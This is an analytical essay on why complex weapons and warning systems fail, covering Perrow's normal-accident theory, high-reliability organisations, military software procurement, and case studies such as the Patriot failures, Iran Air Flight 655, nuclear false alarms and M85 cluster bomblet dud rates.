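Perrow called this a normal accident. He meant that such accidents arise from the nature of the system, even if nobody does anything badly wrong, not that they are frequent. He traced them to two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which a system has if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is more complex in this sense than an assembly line, where a fault in the middle does not interact with a fault at the end.

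The other property is tight coupling, or a lack of slack between one failure and the next. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can easily understand how it fails. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can replace an absent lecturer or reverse a bad decision. Perrow expected normal accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and he included nuclear power plants, nuclear weapons and military early-warning systems among them.

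Such systems also create a dilemma for managers. Someone with a view of the whole system has to give immediate orders when failures spread quickly, but the people closest to the equipment need freedom to investigate and improvise when failures interact in unfamiliar ways. Perrow doubted that an organisation could provide both. If such a system could kill hundreds of people at once, he wanted its owners to abandon it, scale it back sharply, or redesign it with simpler interactions and more slack.

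Engineers often respond to an accident by adding a safety device, but the device is another part that can fail. The fourth failure Perrow lists at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device, the relief valve's indicator light. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), Perrow argues that backup equipment adds to interactive complexity and so makes normal accidents more likely. The publisher's summary of *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the 1986 meltdown.

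The political scientist Scott Sagan found a military example. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the cause was a Soviet attack or only a broken communications link. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar, the bomber and the radar would have gone silent together, as they would have in an attack.

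Safety devices can still do more good than harm. At Three Mile Island the automatic shutdown worked, and the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. A thick wall can interact with little else in the system, whereas an alarm or an automatic pump can mislead the people who respond to it.

### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents, including the US Navy's aircraft carriers and the air traffic control system. On a carrier, a young and constantly changing crew launches and lands jets close to fuel and explosives. The researchers found that a strict chain of command governs routine work, but during flight operations authority shifts to whoever knows most about the immediate problem. Even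 a junior sailor can stop a landing. When air traffic is heavy, controllers gather behind a busy colleague and watch the screen for anything they miss.

These findings bear on Perrow's dilemma because an organisation that can centralise in quiet periods and decentralise when something goes wrong does not have to choose between the two. High-reliability theorists also emphasise constant training and learning from small errors. According to *High reliability organizations* (2019), the systems engineer Nancy Leveson examines the same features of accidents as Perrow but is more confident that people can manage them.

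The US submarine fleet provides some of the best evidence for this view. Scharre reports that the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. After the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. In the next forty years it lost one submarine, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Scharre doubts that armed forces could apply the same standards to autonomous weapons across many services and countries, and notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. Submariners also have a personal interest in safety because an accident could kill them, while a drone operator may be many miles from anyone the drone hits by mistake.

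Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses in American nuclear forces. These forces had money, discipline and a very strong reason to avoid mistakes, so they were a promising case for high-reliability theory. But Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. According to Perrow, Sagan found that training was often ineffective and that organisations failed to learn from accidents or drew harmful lessons from them. Sagan attributed this partly to rivalry between groups protecting their own interests, which gave him a further reason to expect accidents.

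The same record includes no accidental nuclear explosion and no accidental war. A high-reliability theorist can credit the safeguards for this, while a follower of Perrow can credit luck. Near misses can't show which explanation is right unless someone can estimate how close each one came to disaster.

### Objections to Perrow

Perrow's theory predicts an accident eventually but gives no date, so no number of safe years can disprove it. It also gives no yearly probability, which someone deciding whether to keep a weapon for 50 years needs to know at least roughly. Over that period, a yearly chance of 0.1% gives about a 5% chance of at least one accident, 1% gives about 40%, and 5% gives about 92%.

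In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow forecast about 16 further serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years. The forecast is hard to score because "near accident" is a loose term, but the NRC still lists Three Mile Island as the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power.

Critics also dispute Perrow's main example, Three Mile Island. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, argued that management failures readily explain the accident. Perrow's own article contains evidence for this. In September 1977 a relief valve failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators cut back the emergency water, as operators later did at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at only about 9% of capacity, and the operators found the fault in time. An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox,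 the company that built both reactors, investigated and wrote a memo proposing to warn every plant with similar equipment. The company circulated the memo internally for months and sent it out only after the Three Mile Island accident.

Perrow replied that warnings look important mainly in hindsight. The NRC was receiving about 2,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety, and nobody could act on all of them. This is a fair point about the reports in general, but Hopkins has the better argument on this accident, because the memo came from the manufacturer's own engineer and described the same mistake that the operators at Three Mile Island later made.

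Few other disasters fit the theory. Perrow wrote that the *Challenger* space shuttle, Bhopal, Chernobyl and *Exxon Valdez* accidents were not normal accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. These exclusions show that he did not stretch the theory to cover every disaster. He also cited a 1999 study of petrochemical plants that measured complexity and coupling and supported the theory. But the exclusions make the theory less important to the argument against weapons. If most accidents are preventable but organisations keep failing to prevent them, people still die, but because of weak institutions rather than a limit on what engineering can achieve.

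Some complex industries have also become much safer. Perrow accepted that commercial flying was safer than staying at home, and that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled had found ways to become simpler or more loosely coupled. Jet engines have fewer interactions than piston engines, for example, and air traffic controllers gained time to deal with problems by keeping aircraft in separate lanes. So a system prone to normal accidents today need not remain so. Loose coupling may be harder to achieve in weapons, since an enemy partly controls how fast events unfold.

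Most industrial accidents fall short of catastrophe. The gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984. Perrow cites a US government count of 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same potential. None became a disaster, because the other necessary conditions were missing, such as the right wind and a large population nearby with no warning. Weapons accidents are less likely to be limited in this way, because weapons are designed to carry an explosive to a target and detonate it there.

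### How armed forces buy software

Perrow and the high-reliability theorists paid most attention to systems already in service. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that the decisive mistakes in military software often come years earlier, when officials and contractors decide what it should do. American military software has usually followed the "waterfall" method, in which contractors complete requirements, design, programming and testing in that order. Operators try the system near the end, when big changes are slow and expensive and it may be too late to fix the faults that testers find. Ding argues that this leads to confusing controls and leaves some dangers undiscovered, because the programmers do not know how soldiers will use the system.

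Ding used process tracing, which means reconstructing the events in a case and checking them against the evidence each theory predicts. He looked for evidence that fitted only his own theory, such as a known fault that had not made the system more complex and that extra training could not have fixed. He also looked for signs that procurement decisions had created the complexity or the unprepared crews that cause accidents according to the other theories. He drew on declassified documents, archived discussions and interviews with people who had developed and tested the systems.

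Three of Ding's four cases were accidents that other writers had used to illustrate the older theories: the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes* in 1988, the attacks on friendly aircraft by Patriot missile batteries in 2003, and the collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* with an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017. In the first two, he found that engineers or users had pointed out relevant weaknesses beforehand, but the design was not changed.

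Ten sailors died on the *McCain*. The ship's new navigation system had touch screens in place of mechanical throttles, and its backup mode let crew members at different stations take over the steering. This mode removed some built-in safeguards, but the captain often used it, partly because he did not understand some of the automated functions. High-reliability theorists think systems are safer when experienced operators are free to depart from procedure, but here that freedom added to the danger. The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors specialists when it modernised the system. The crews it surveyed after the collision overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

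The fourth case was a success. In August 2021 the US Air Force used planning software from its in-house developer, Kessel Run, to schedule flights out of Kabul. Kessel Run had built the software through repeated trials with its users. When the number of flights overloaded it, the programmers made several repairs within 12 hours, based on what users said they needed. The airlift carried more than 120,000 people.

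Ding's cases are good evidence that procurement contributed to the accidents, but they can't show how much it raised the risk. Perrow had complained that investigators blame whatever conditions they find at the scene of an accident without checking how many safe plants had the same conditions. The Pentagon has bought a lot of software by the waterfall method, and Ding did not compare his three accidents with systems that never had one. He acknowledges that the Kabul software was shown to work in only one mission, where a mistake would have had less serious consequences than in the other cases.

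Ding's remedy of frequent updates lets programmers fix the problems users report, but Littlewood and Strigini warned that each repair may introduce a new fault and make earlier test results less useful. That risk may be worth taking for a drone that flies every day, but Ding himself suggests that continuous updating may be inappropriate for nuclear command and control.

### How much harm a failure can do

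Whatever causes a weapon to fail, the harm depends partly on how soon someone can stop it. Scharre's 2016 framework for autonomous weapons starts with inherent hazard, the harm a weapon could do by performing its task wrongly, which depends on its warhead, the kind of target it attacks and its surroundings. Time to correction is how long a failure lasts before someone stops it. Damage potential is the total harm the weapon could do in that time, and it also depends on the weapon's ammunition, range and rate of fire. A drone that carries six missiles and can fire one every ten minutes could make about three wrong strikes if its operator needed half an hour to notice a fault and intervene, or six if the operator couldn't reach it.

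Scharre applied the framework to several weapons that hunt enemy radars. He imagined that they all used the same seeker, the component that detects a target, and that it had the same tendency to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars:

- The HARM homing missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator already knows of or suspects. It has little time to find a wrong target, and the operator can respond to a mistake by not firing another.
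- The Harpy loitering munition searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to come across a wrong target. It can still hit only one, but its operators may be unable to recall others already in the air.
- A fully autonomous drone with several missiles might search for 8 to 24 hours over thousands of miles. It could go on attacking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

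If a person had to approve each shot, the drone's damage potential would fall to roughly that of the HARM. This requires a working radio link and an operator who does more than approve whatever the computer suggests. Designers must also decide what the drone does when it loses the link. It could fire only at targets a person has already approved, fire in self-defense as well, or keep looking for new targets.

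Scharre claims that a failure can do more harm when nobody can interrupt it. He accepts that autonomous weapons might fail less often than weapons under human control, so the comparison does not show that they will kill more people by mistake overall.

### When every copy has the same fault

Scharre also considers the combined damage that all weapons of one type could do, because identical software usually has identical flaws. Suppose an army has 10,000 autonomous weapons, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of a dangerous fault on a given day. The expected number of failures that day is one, whether the faults are independent or shared.

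Suppose each of 10,000 weapons has a 0.01% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, there is about a 37% chance that no weapon fails, a 37% chance that exactly one does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. The chance of ten or more failures is about one in nine million. If the only possible cause of failure is a flaw present in all the weapons or none, there is a 99.99% chance that none fails and a 0.01% chance that all 10,000 do. Real flaws often fall between these extremes. For instance, a flaw that appears only in fog affects only the weapons in fog.

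Scharre points out that although soldiers also make mistakes, and one mistake can kill many people, thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. An army could imitate this variety by buying two designs, with 5,000 weapons of each. If the designs failed independently, the chance of losing control of all 10,000 weapons would fall to one in 100 million, although the chance of losing control of at least 5,000 would roughly double. As with separately written programs, the real benefit would probably be smaller, because the designs would share some weaknesses.

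With nuclear weapons, shared faults matter most in the software that warns of attacks or controls launches, where one flaw could affect decisions about many warheads.

### Machines reacting to machines

Some failures involve the weapons of two opposing sides. Scharre's main evidence for this comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. US regulators concluded that an automated program started the fall by completing a sale in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours, and that high-speed trading programs then reacted to it. Other researchers disputed this account, and US prosecutors later charged a trader in London with manipulating the market. But the analyses Scharre reviewed agree that automated trading at least made the fall worse.

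Autonomous weapons could interact in a similar way. Suppose two rival navies send out robotic patrol boats during a crisis. Each navy programs its boats to aim at any foreign vessel that comes too close, and to fire at any that aims at them. Both rules are meant for defence, but when two boats meet, one aims, the other fires, and boats nearby join in. No component has broken, but this is still a malfunction because neither government intended to start a battle.

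Testing can't rule this out, because each side keeps its software secret from the other. If one side works out the rules the other's software follows, it can use them to provoke an attack. Competition also removes the slack that Perrow wanted designers to add. A navy that makes its boats wait for human approval may lose them to an enemy whose boats don't wait. During the nuclear false alarms of the Cold War, officers had at least a few minutes to doubt what their computers reported.

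The comparison with the stock market is limited because trading programs can act thousands of times a second, while boats and missiles take time to travel and ammunition runs out. Scharre thinks that in many uses a person could approve each target without much delay. The danger is greater when missiles are already in the air or jamming has cut the weapons off from their operators.

Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices fall too fast. On one day in August 2015 they tripped more than 1,000 times. War has no regulator to impose a halt, so armed forces would have to build their own circuit breakers, perhaps by programming weapons to stop after a first exchange of fire and wait for orders. A government might be reluctant to do this unless it could check that its opponent had done the same.

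## Recorded malfunctions of weapons and warning systems

Official inquiries have reconstructed some military malfunctions almost minute by minute. Most of the well-documented cases involve air defences and nuclear warning systems, which depended on computers earlier than most other weapons did.

### The clock error at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A battery of Patriot air-defence missiles was guarding the nearby air base but never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a review by the auditors of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

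When the Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would be a moment later and ignored everything outside that area. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time. The clock counted tenths of a second since the computer started, and the computer multiplied this count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 can't be written exactly in binary, just as one third can't in decimals. The computer kept only 24 binary digits, which made each tenth about 0.000000095 seconds too short. After 100 hours, the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths and the error had grown to 0.34 seconds, long enough for a Scud to travel more than half a kilometre.

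The same error in every time reading would have done little harm, because the computer needed only the time between two radar pulses. The numerical analyst Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that programmers had put a more accurate conversion into some parts of the software but had missed others, so the computer was subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one and the errors no longer cancelled out.

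The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the predicted area shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. Because the error grew steadily, officials could have calculated from this data that the system would lose track of Scuds after about 20 hours, but they did not. They assumed that other crews didn't run their batteries for so long. The Patriot's designers had expected it to defend Europe against aircraft and to stay in one place for only a few hours, but the batteries in Saudi Arabia stayed in place and ran for days.

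Programmers released corrected software for the Patriot missile system on 16 February 1991. Five days later the Patriot project office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud hit, and the corrected software arrived the next day. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. After the war the Army tested whether long running times caused any other problems.

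People knew about this software fault but managed it badly. Less autonomy would not have saved the barracks, because the computer had already discarded the radar echoes the crew needed, and nobody can aim at a Scud by hand. More automation might have, such as an automatic alert to restart the system. The soldiers died because a defensive weapon failed to fire. The Patriot failures twelve years later were of a different kind, because the missiles were fired at friendly aircraft.

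### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recounts that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriots work at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, had advised against using the automatic mode on ordinary aircraft. The Army adopted the mode against Scud missiles in 1991 and came to trust it too much.

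In the early hours of 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing the pilot and navigator. The computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors, including these:

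- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault. The likeliest cause was a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery could also have queried the aircraft in an unencrypted mode, but it did not have the codes loaded.
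- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about other traffic.
- The Army had trained its crews to fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

The British inquiry also blamed "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. The crew made the decision to fire. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its transponder after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any transponder failure would trigger a warning.

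After the first accident, American commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and standby was what had kept them from firing. The first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

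The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different version, based on an official summary. Two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile and became more confident as their reports agreed. The centre then ordered the launch. The two accounts conflict on whether anyone meant to fire. If interference caused the false track, the agreement between the batteries was weak evidence of a missile, since the same interference could have misled both.

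American Patriot units fired at 11 targets in the war, two of them friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports this as an 18% error rate. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of Pentagon advisers, so the Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights. The two rates differ because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even very rare mistakes made up a large share of the shots. The same batteries intercepted eight of the nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably the ninth.

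Both shootdowns involved machine faults and human errors. Operational tests had already shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that the crews' training never covered this. The friend-or-foe system had also performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The Board and Hawley recommended giving operators more control, and the Army developed new software to correct many of the problems.

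If Hawley's account is right, less autonomy would probably have saved the F/A-18, because nobody would have given a separate order to fire. It is less clear that it would have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down did authorise the attack. Scharre describes a person who must authorise each attack as a natural fail-safe, but this crew had almost no information except what the computer gave them, so their approval added little protection.

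### Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

In the deadliest of these cases, the computer had the right information. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which used the Aegis system to track aircraft and guide its missiles, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was in Iranian waters, fighting Iranian gunboats, when the airliner took off from an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide what the approaching aircraft was.

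The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wrote that the Aegis combat system had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. He described two mistakes by the crew. An operator picked up a transponder signal associated with Iranian F-14s and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The airliner was not sending that signal. The operator had left his equipment set to the area around the airfield, where it may have detected another aircraft. The crew also began telling Captain Rogers, 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, that the aircraft was descending, although it was climbing.

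The *Vincennes* had no rate-of-climb display. *Machine Failing* reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued for one in the 1970s. His managers objected that screen space was limited and that the radar's altitude readings might be too imprecise. The crew therefore had to compare successive altitudes in their heads during a battle, and someone may have read the shrinking distance to the aircraft as a falling altitude. Another possible explanation is that Aegis changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and gave the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about 4474 would then have seen an aircraft descending.

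Crowe doubted that either mistake was decisive, because the aircraft was flying straight at the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. He thought Rogers had acted reasonably. But the frigate USS *Sides*, which was tracking the same aircraft, judged it non-hostile seconds before the *Vincennes* fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. A crew could therefore judge the aircraft correctly, at least when it was not in a gunfight. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Navy disciplined nobody but would change the Aegis displays and give operators psychological tests.

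The shooting down of Flight 655 was mainly human error, made more likely by a poor display. A program that automatically compared the aircraft's altitude and transponder code with those of a civil flight and alerted the captain would probably have helped. Letting Aegis decide when to fire might not have helped. Crowe noted that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and a system set to attack anything that approached and ignored warnings would also have shot down Flight 655.

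In December 2024 the USS *Gettysburg*, another Aegis cruiser, mistakenly fired two missiles at American jets operating from the carrier it was escorting. One missile hit a jet, forcing its crew to eject, and the other narrowly missed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Navy investigators found the incident entirely avoidable and blamed miscommunication and oversights that followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

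### The gun at Lohatlha, 2007

On 12 October 2007 a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and wounded 14 at the Lohatlha training ground. The gun can follow targets under computer control. During a live-fire exercise it jammed, then swung round and fired a short burst along the line of guns beside it.

In early 2008 the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, announced that a military inquiry had blamed an undetected mechanical failure, reportedly a small broken pin. He held the manufacturer responsible, but the company disputed this. Journalists had initially suspected the computer, and writers still cite the case as a killing by a robot. Little has been published about what the army changed afterwards.

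If the inquiry was right, the fault was in the machinery and not in how the gun selected targets. More or less autonomy would then have made no difference, but a solid barrier to stop the barrels from turning towards people might have helped. The accident still clearly illustrates the malfunction argument, because the gun killed people without anyone deciding to fire at them. It also shows that a weapon can do this without sophisticated software.

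### Nuclear false alarms

Nuclear warning systems have malfunctioned too, but nobody died in the best-known cases. On 9 November 1979, data from a training tape entered the live American warning system. Screens at NORAD, the command in Colorado that watches for attacks on North America, and at other American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile strike. *Machine Failing* describes two coincidences that made the error harder to foresee. A circuit at a ground station failed briefly at the same time, and the training data began with message number 002 just after real message number 001.

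The Air Force launched fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. The Air Force later built a separate site so that tests would not run on the live system.

On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles, showed a constantly changing number of incoming missiles. NORAD's computers continually sent test messages reporting zero missiles, to confirm that the lines were working. A faulty 46-cent chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines, but the command posts' displays did not match and the sensors had detected nothing. The fault recurred three days later. Engineers then changed the test messages and added an automatic check for garbled data.

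The Soviet alarm came at a more dangerous time. *Army of None*, Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, recounts that Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and feared retaliation. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new satellite system called Oko reported an American missile launch, and soon four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he distrusted the new system and did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles. Ground radars detected nothing in the following minutes. Investigators concluded that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames, and engineers added a cross-check against other satellites.

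Either American alarm would have led to a launch only if NORAD had judged the attack real despite its own sensors, senior officers had brought in the president, the president had ordered a launch within minutes, and missile crews had obeyed. In 1979 and 1980 the process stopped before it reached the president. In the Soviet case, Petrov or a superior would have had to report the attack as genuine, and the country's leaders would have had to order a response without radar confirmation.

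Machine faults caused the 1980 and 1983 alarms, and people recognized both as false. In 1979 a person had probably put the training data into the system, so that alarm combined human and machine error. Better automation, such as the check for garbled data, could have prevented some of these problems. But giving the computers authority to launch would have taken the decision away from the people who noticed the mistakes.

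The *Vincennes* case seems to support the opposite conclusion, since the computer was right and the people were wrong. The cases differ partly because NORAD's officers could check a warning against separate sensors, while Rogers relied on a few people reading from the same system in the middle of a battle. The risks of waiting also differed. If Rogers had waited and the aircraft had been a fighter, he might have lost his ship. A nuclear power that waits a few minutes may lose some of its missiles, but it can still retaliate from submarines. These differences are a strong reason to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, but a weaker reason to require human approval of every shot by a ship's missile defence.

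### What inquiries leave out

A single well-documented case proves that a kind of malfunction can happen, and a good inquiry can explain how. But case reports usually cannot provide a failure rate, because they rarely record how many similar weapons worked properly over the same period. The count of 41,000 friendly flights in the Patriot case is an exception, but it covers only one month of one war.

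The published cases are also unrepresentative. The Soviet Union kept the 1983 alarm secret, and it became widely known only in the 1990s. The Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot is still classified. Most of the detailed cases are American, partly because the United States publishes more than other military powers, so a list of known accidents is weak evidence of whose weapons are safest. Investigators give more attention to a downed airliner or a dead pilot than to cluster bomblets that fail to explode and later kill farmers one at a time.

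Even a thorough inquiry may stop tracing causes at a convenient point. *Machine Failing* argues that boards of military operators tend to avoid blaming the officials who bought the system. The official report on the *Vincennes* mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. The American investigation of the Tornado shootdown emphasised the aircraft's failed transponder and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British investigation spread the blame much more widely. First accounts are even less reliable. Crowe initially said that Flight 655 had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, but the investigation found that it had been climbing at a lower speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

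### Luck or safeguards

High-reliability theorists can cite how officers handled the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 as support. Each time, one part of the warning system failed, and officers found the error within minutes by comparing that part with others. No one had to act heroically, and a launch would have required several more mistakes by different people. Each alarm also led to repairs that made the same fault less likely to recur.

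Others think the world was lucky. The faulty chip in 1980 produced numbers that made little sense, and the satellite in 1983 reported only five missiles. A fault that imitated a plausible attack would have been harder to dismiss. None of the three alarms happened during a direct confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis, when officers might have expected an attack and believed the alarm more readily. In 1983 a different duty officer might have passed the warning on as real, though his superiors might still have doubted it.

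Three alarms without a launch are weak evidence that a future alarm would not lead to one. At the 95% confidence level that testers use, this record is still compatible with a launch probability as high as 63% per alarm.

Counting smaller alarms gives a larger sample but mixes very different events. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in 1980 that the American warning system had produced about 150 false indications of attack in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to evaluate. Only four led to a higher state of alert. If all 150 had been equally likely to cause a launch, the fact that none did would suggest a chance of at most about 2% each. At 100 such alarms a year, a 2% chance each would still make a launch within the year more likely than not. The real chance was surely far lower for most of them, but that judgement depends on knowing how the safeguards worked,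 because 150 alarms without a launch are too few to show it.

The details of the two American cases suggest that safeguards mattered more than luck, because separate sensors contradicted the false warnings and several people could see this. Luck probably mattered more in 1983, when Petrov had to judge the satellite's warning before the radars could confirm or refute it.

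## Failure rates of weapons in use

Armies rarely publish how often they use a weapon or how often it fails. Cluster munitions have the best-measured failure rates, because many of their unexploded submunitions stay on the ground, where other people can count them.

### The M85 bomblet in Lebanon

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters bomblets, which should explode when they land. Bomblets that fail to explode, called duds, may kill a farmer or a child years later. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). The total includes both people hit during attacks and people who came across duds.

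Israel Military Industries developed the M85 bomblet to leave fewer duds. If the M85 did not explode on impact, a slow-burning backup fuse was supposed to set it off a few seconds later. The company claimed a failure rate below 1%. When British artillery fired 102,802 M85s in southern Iraq in 2003, commanders assumed a rate of 0.74%, which would have left about 760 duds. Knut Furunes, a bomb-disposal expert who worked there, remembered finding two to four duds for each shell of 49 bomblets, or 4% to 8%, but nobody had kept systematic records.

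Better evidence came from southern Lebanon, where Israel used the M85 bomblet in its 2006 war with Hezbollah. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) measured the failure rate at three sites. King was a former British Army bomb-disposal officer, Dullum a scientist at Norway's defence research institute, and Østern an adviser at the charity Norwegian People's Aid. Israel had not released its firing records, so they worked out the number of bomblets from the shell debris. Each shell had carried 49 bomblets and left behind an empty casing and a separate base. Clearance teams searched the surface and the soil below for these parts and for duds.

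One site had 19 duds from at most four shells, another had 17 from three, and the last had 6 from one. The failure rates were at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. Together, 42 of 392 bomblets failed, or 10.7%, more than ten times the rate the manufacturer claimed.

King and colleagues acknowledge that this sample is biased. People reported sites only where they had found duds, so shells that left none were excluded. But the bias is too small to explain the result. If the true failure rate were 1%, about 61% of shells would leave no duds, and the other 39% would leave an average of 1.3 each. Someone who examined only the shells with duds would measure a failure rate of about 2.6%, still far below 10%.

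Because it was assessing the bomblet and not the shell, the study also excluded shells that had opened too low or hit the ground unopened, which made the M85 look better than it was. At the site with six duds from one shell, three other shells had failed in these ways and left 43 more duds. Counting all four shells gives a failure rate of 25%. Furunes thought the true rate in Lebanon was closer to 40%, according to Dawn (2008). The study's narrower figure is the right one for judging the fuse, but it leaves out many of the duds a farmer could find in the field.

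### Why the tests missed it

Norway tested the same bomblet in 2006 and got a very different result. Of 9,408 bomblets, 104 failed, or 1.11%. The test range was flat, hard gravel, where nearly every bomblet exploded immediately, so the backup fuse came into play only 35 times and worked 26 times. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38%. The backup fuse was supposed to make the M85 safe, but it made little difference to the failure rate in this test and was hardly tested.

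The backup fuse also shared weaknesses with the main one. Both relied on the same detonator, and neither could work until the bomblet had armed itself in flight, which could fail for at least 20 reasons. In Lebanon, about half the duds from shells that had opened properly were fully armed, so both fuses had failed. These armed duds made up roughly 5% of all the bomblets, compared with 0.1% in Norway. Where they had no visible damage, King and colleagues suspected a faulty explosive component.

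They also found that bomblets failed more often when the gun fired them with a stronger charge, because the shell's faster spin damaged them. The failure rate at the strongest charge in the Norwegian tests was 1.47%, and some armies' guns can use a stronger one. But conditions in Lebanon were otherwise favourable, with mostly hard ground, good weather and professional gun crews. The known causes don't obviously explain a tenfold difference, which is a reason for caution about other weapons whose makers have only test results.

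### Would a better fuse have been enough?

The study appeared in December 2007, while governments were negotiating a treaty on cluster munitions. Some wanted to exempt bomblets with self-destruct fuses, or those with a failure rate below a limit such as 1%. Campaigners used the results from Lebanon to argue against both exemptions. According to Human Rights Watch's *Meeting the Challenge*, 94 states signed the resulting Convention on Cluster Munitions on 3 December 2008, after only 15 months of talks. Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study and campaigned for the ban, credits the gap between failure rates in tests and in combat with helping to bring about a comprehensive ban. It has an interest in making that claim, but the treaty does contain no general exemption of either kind.

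Governments did exempt a much narrower group of weapons. Each weapon must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be able to detect and attack a single target, and have electronic devices to destroy or deactivate it if it fails. Some anti-tank shells meet these conditions. Their submunitions descend over an area and fire when their sensors detect a vehicle. The treaty therefore permits some weapons that select their own targets but prohibits simpler ones that leave too many explosives behind.

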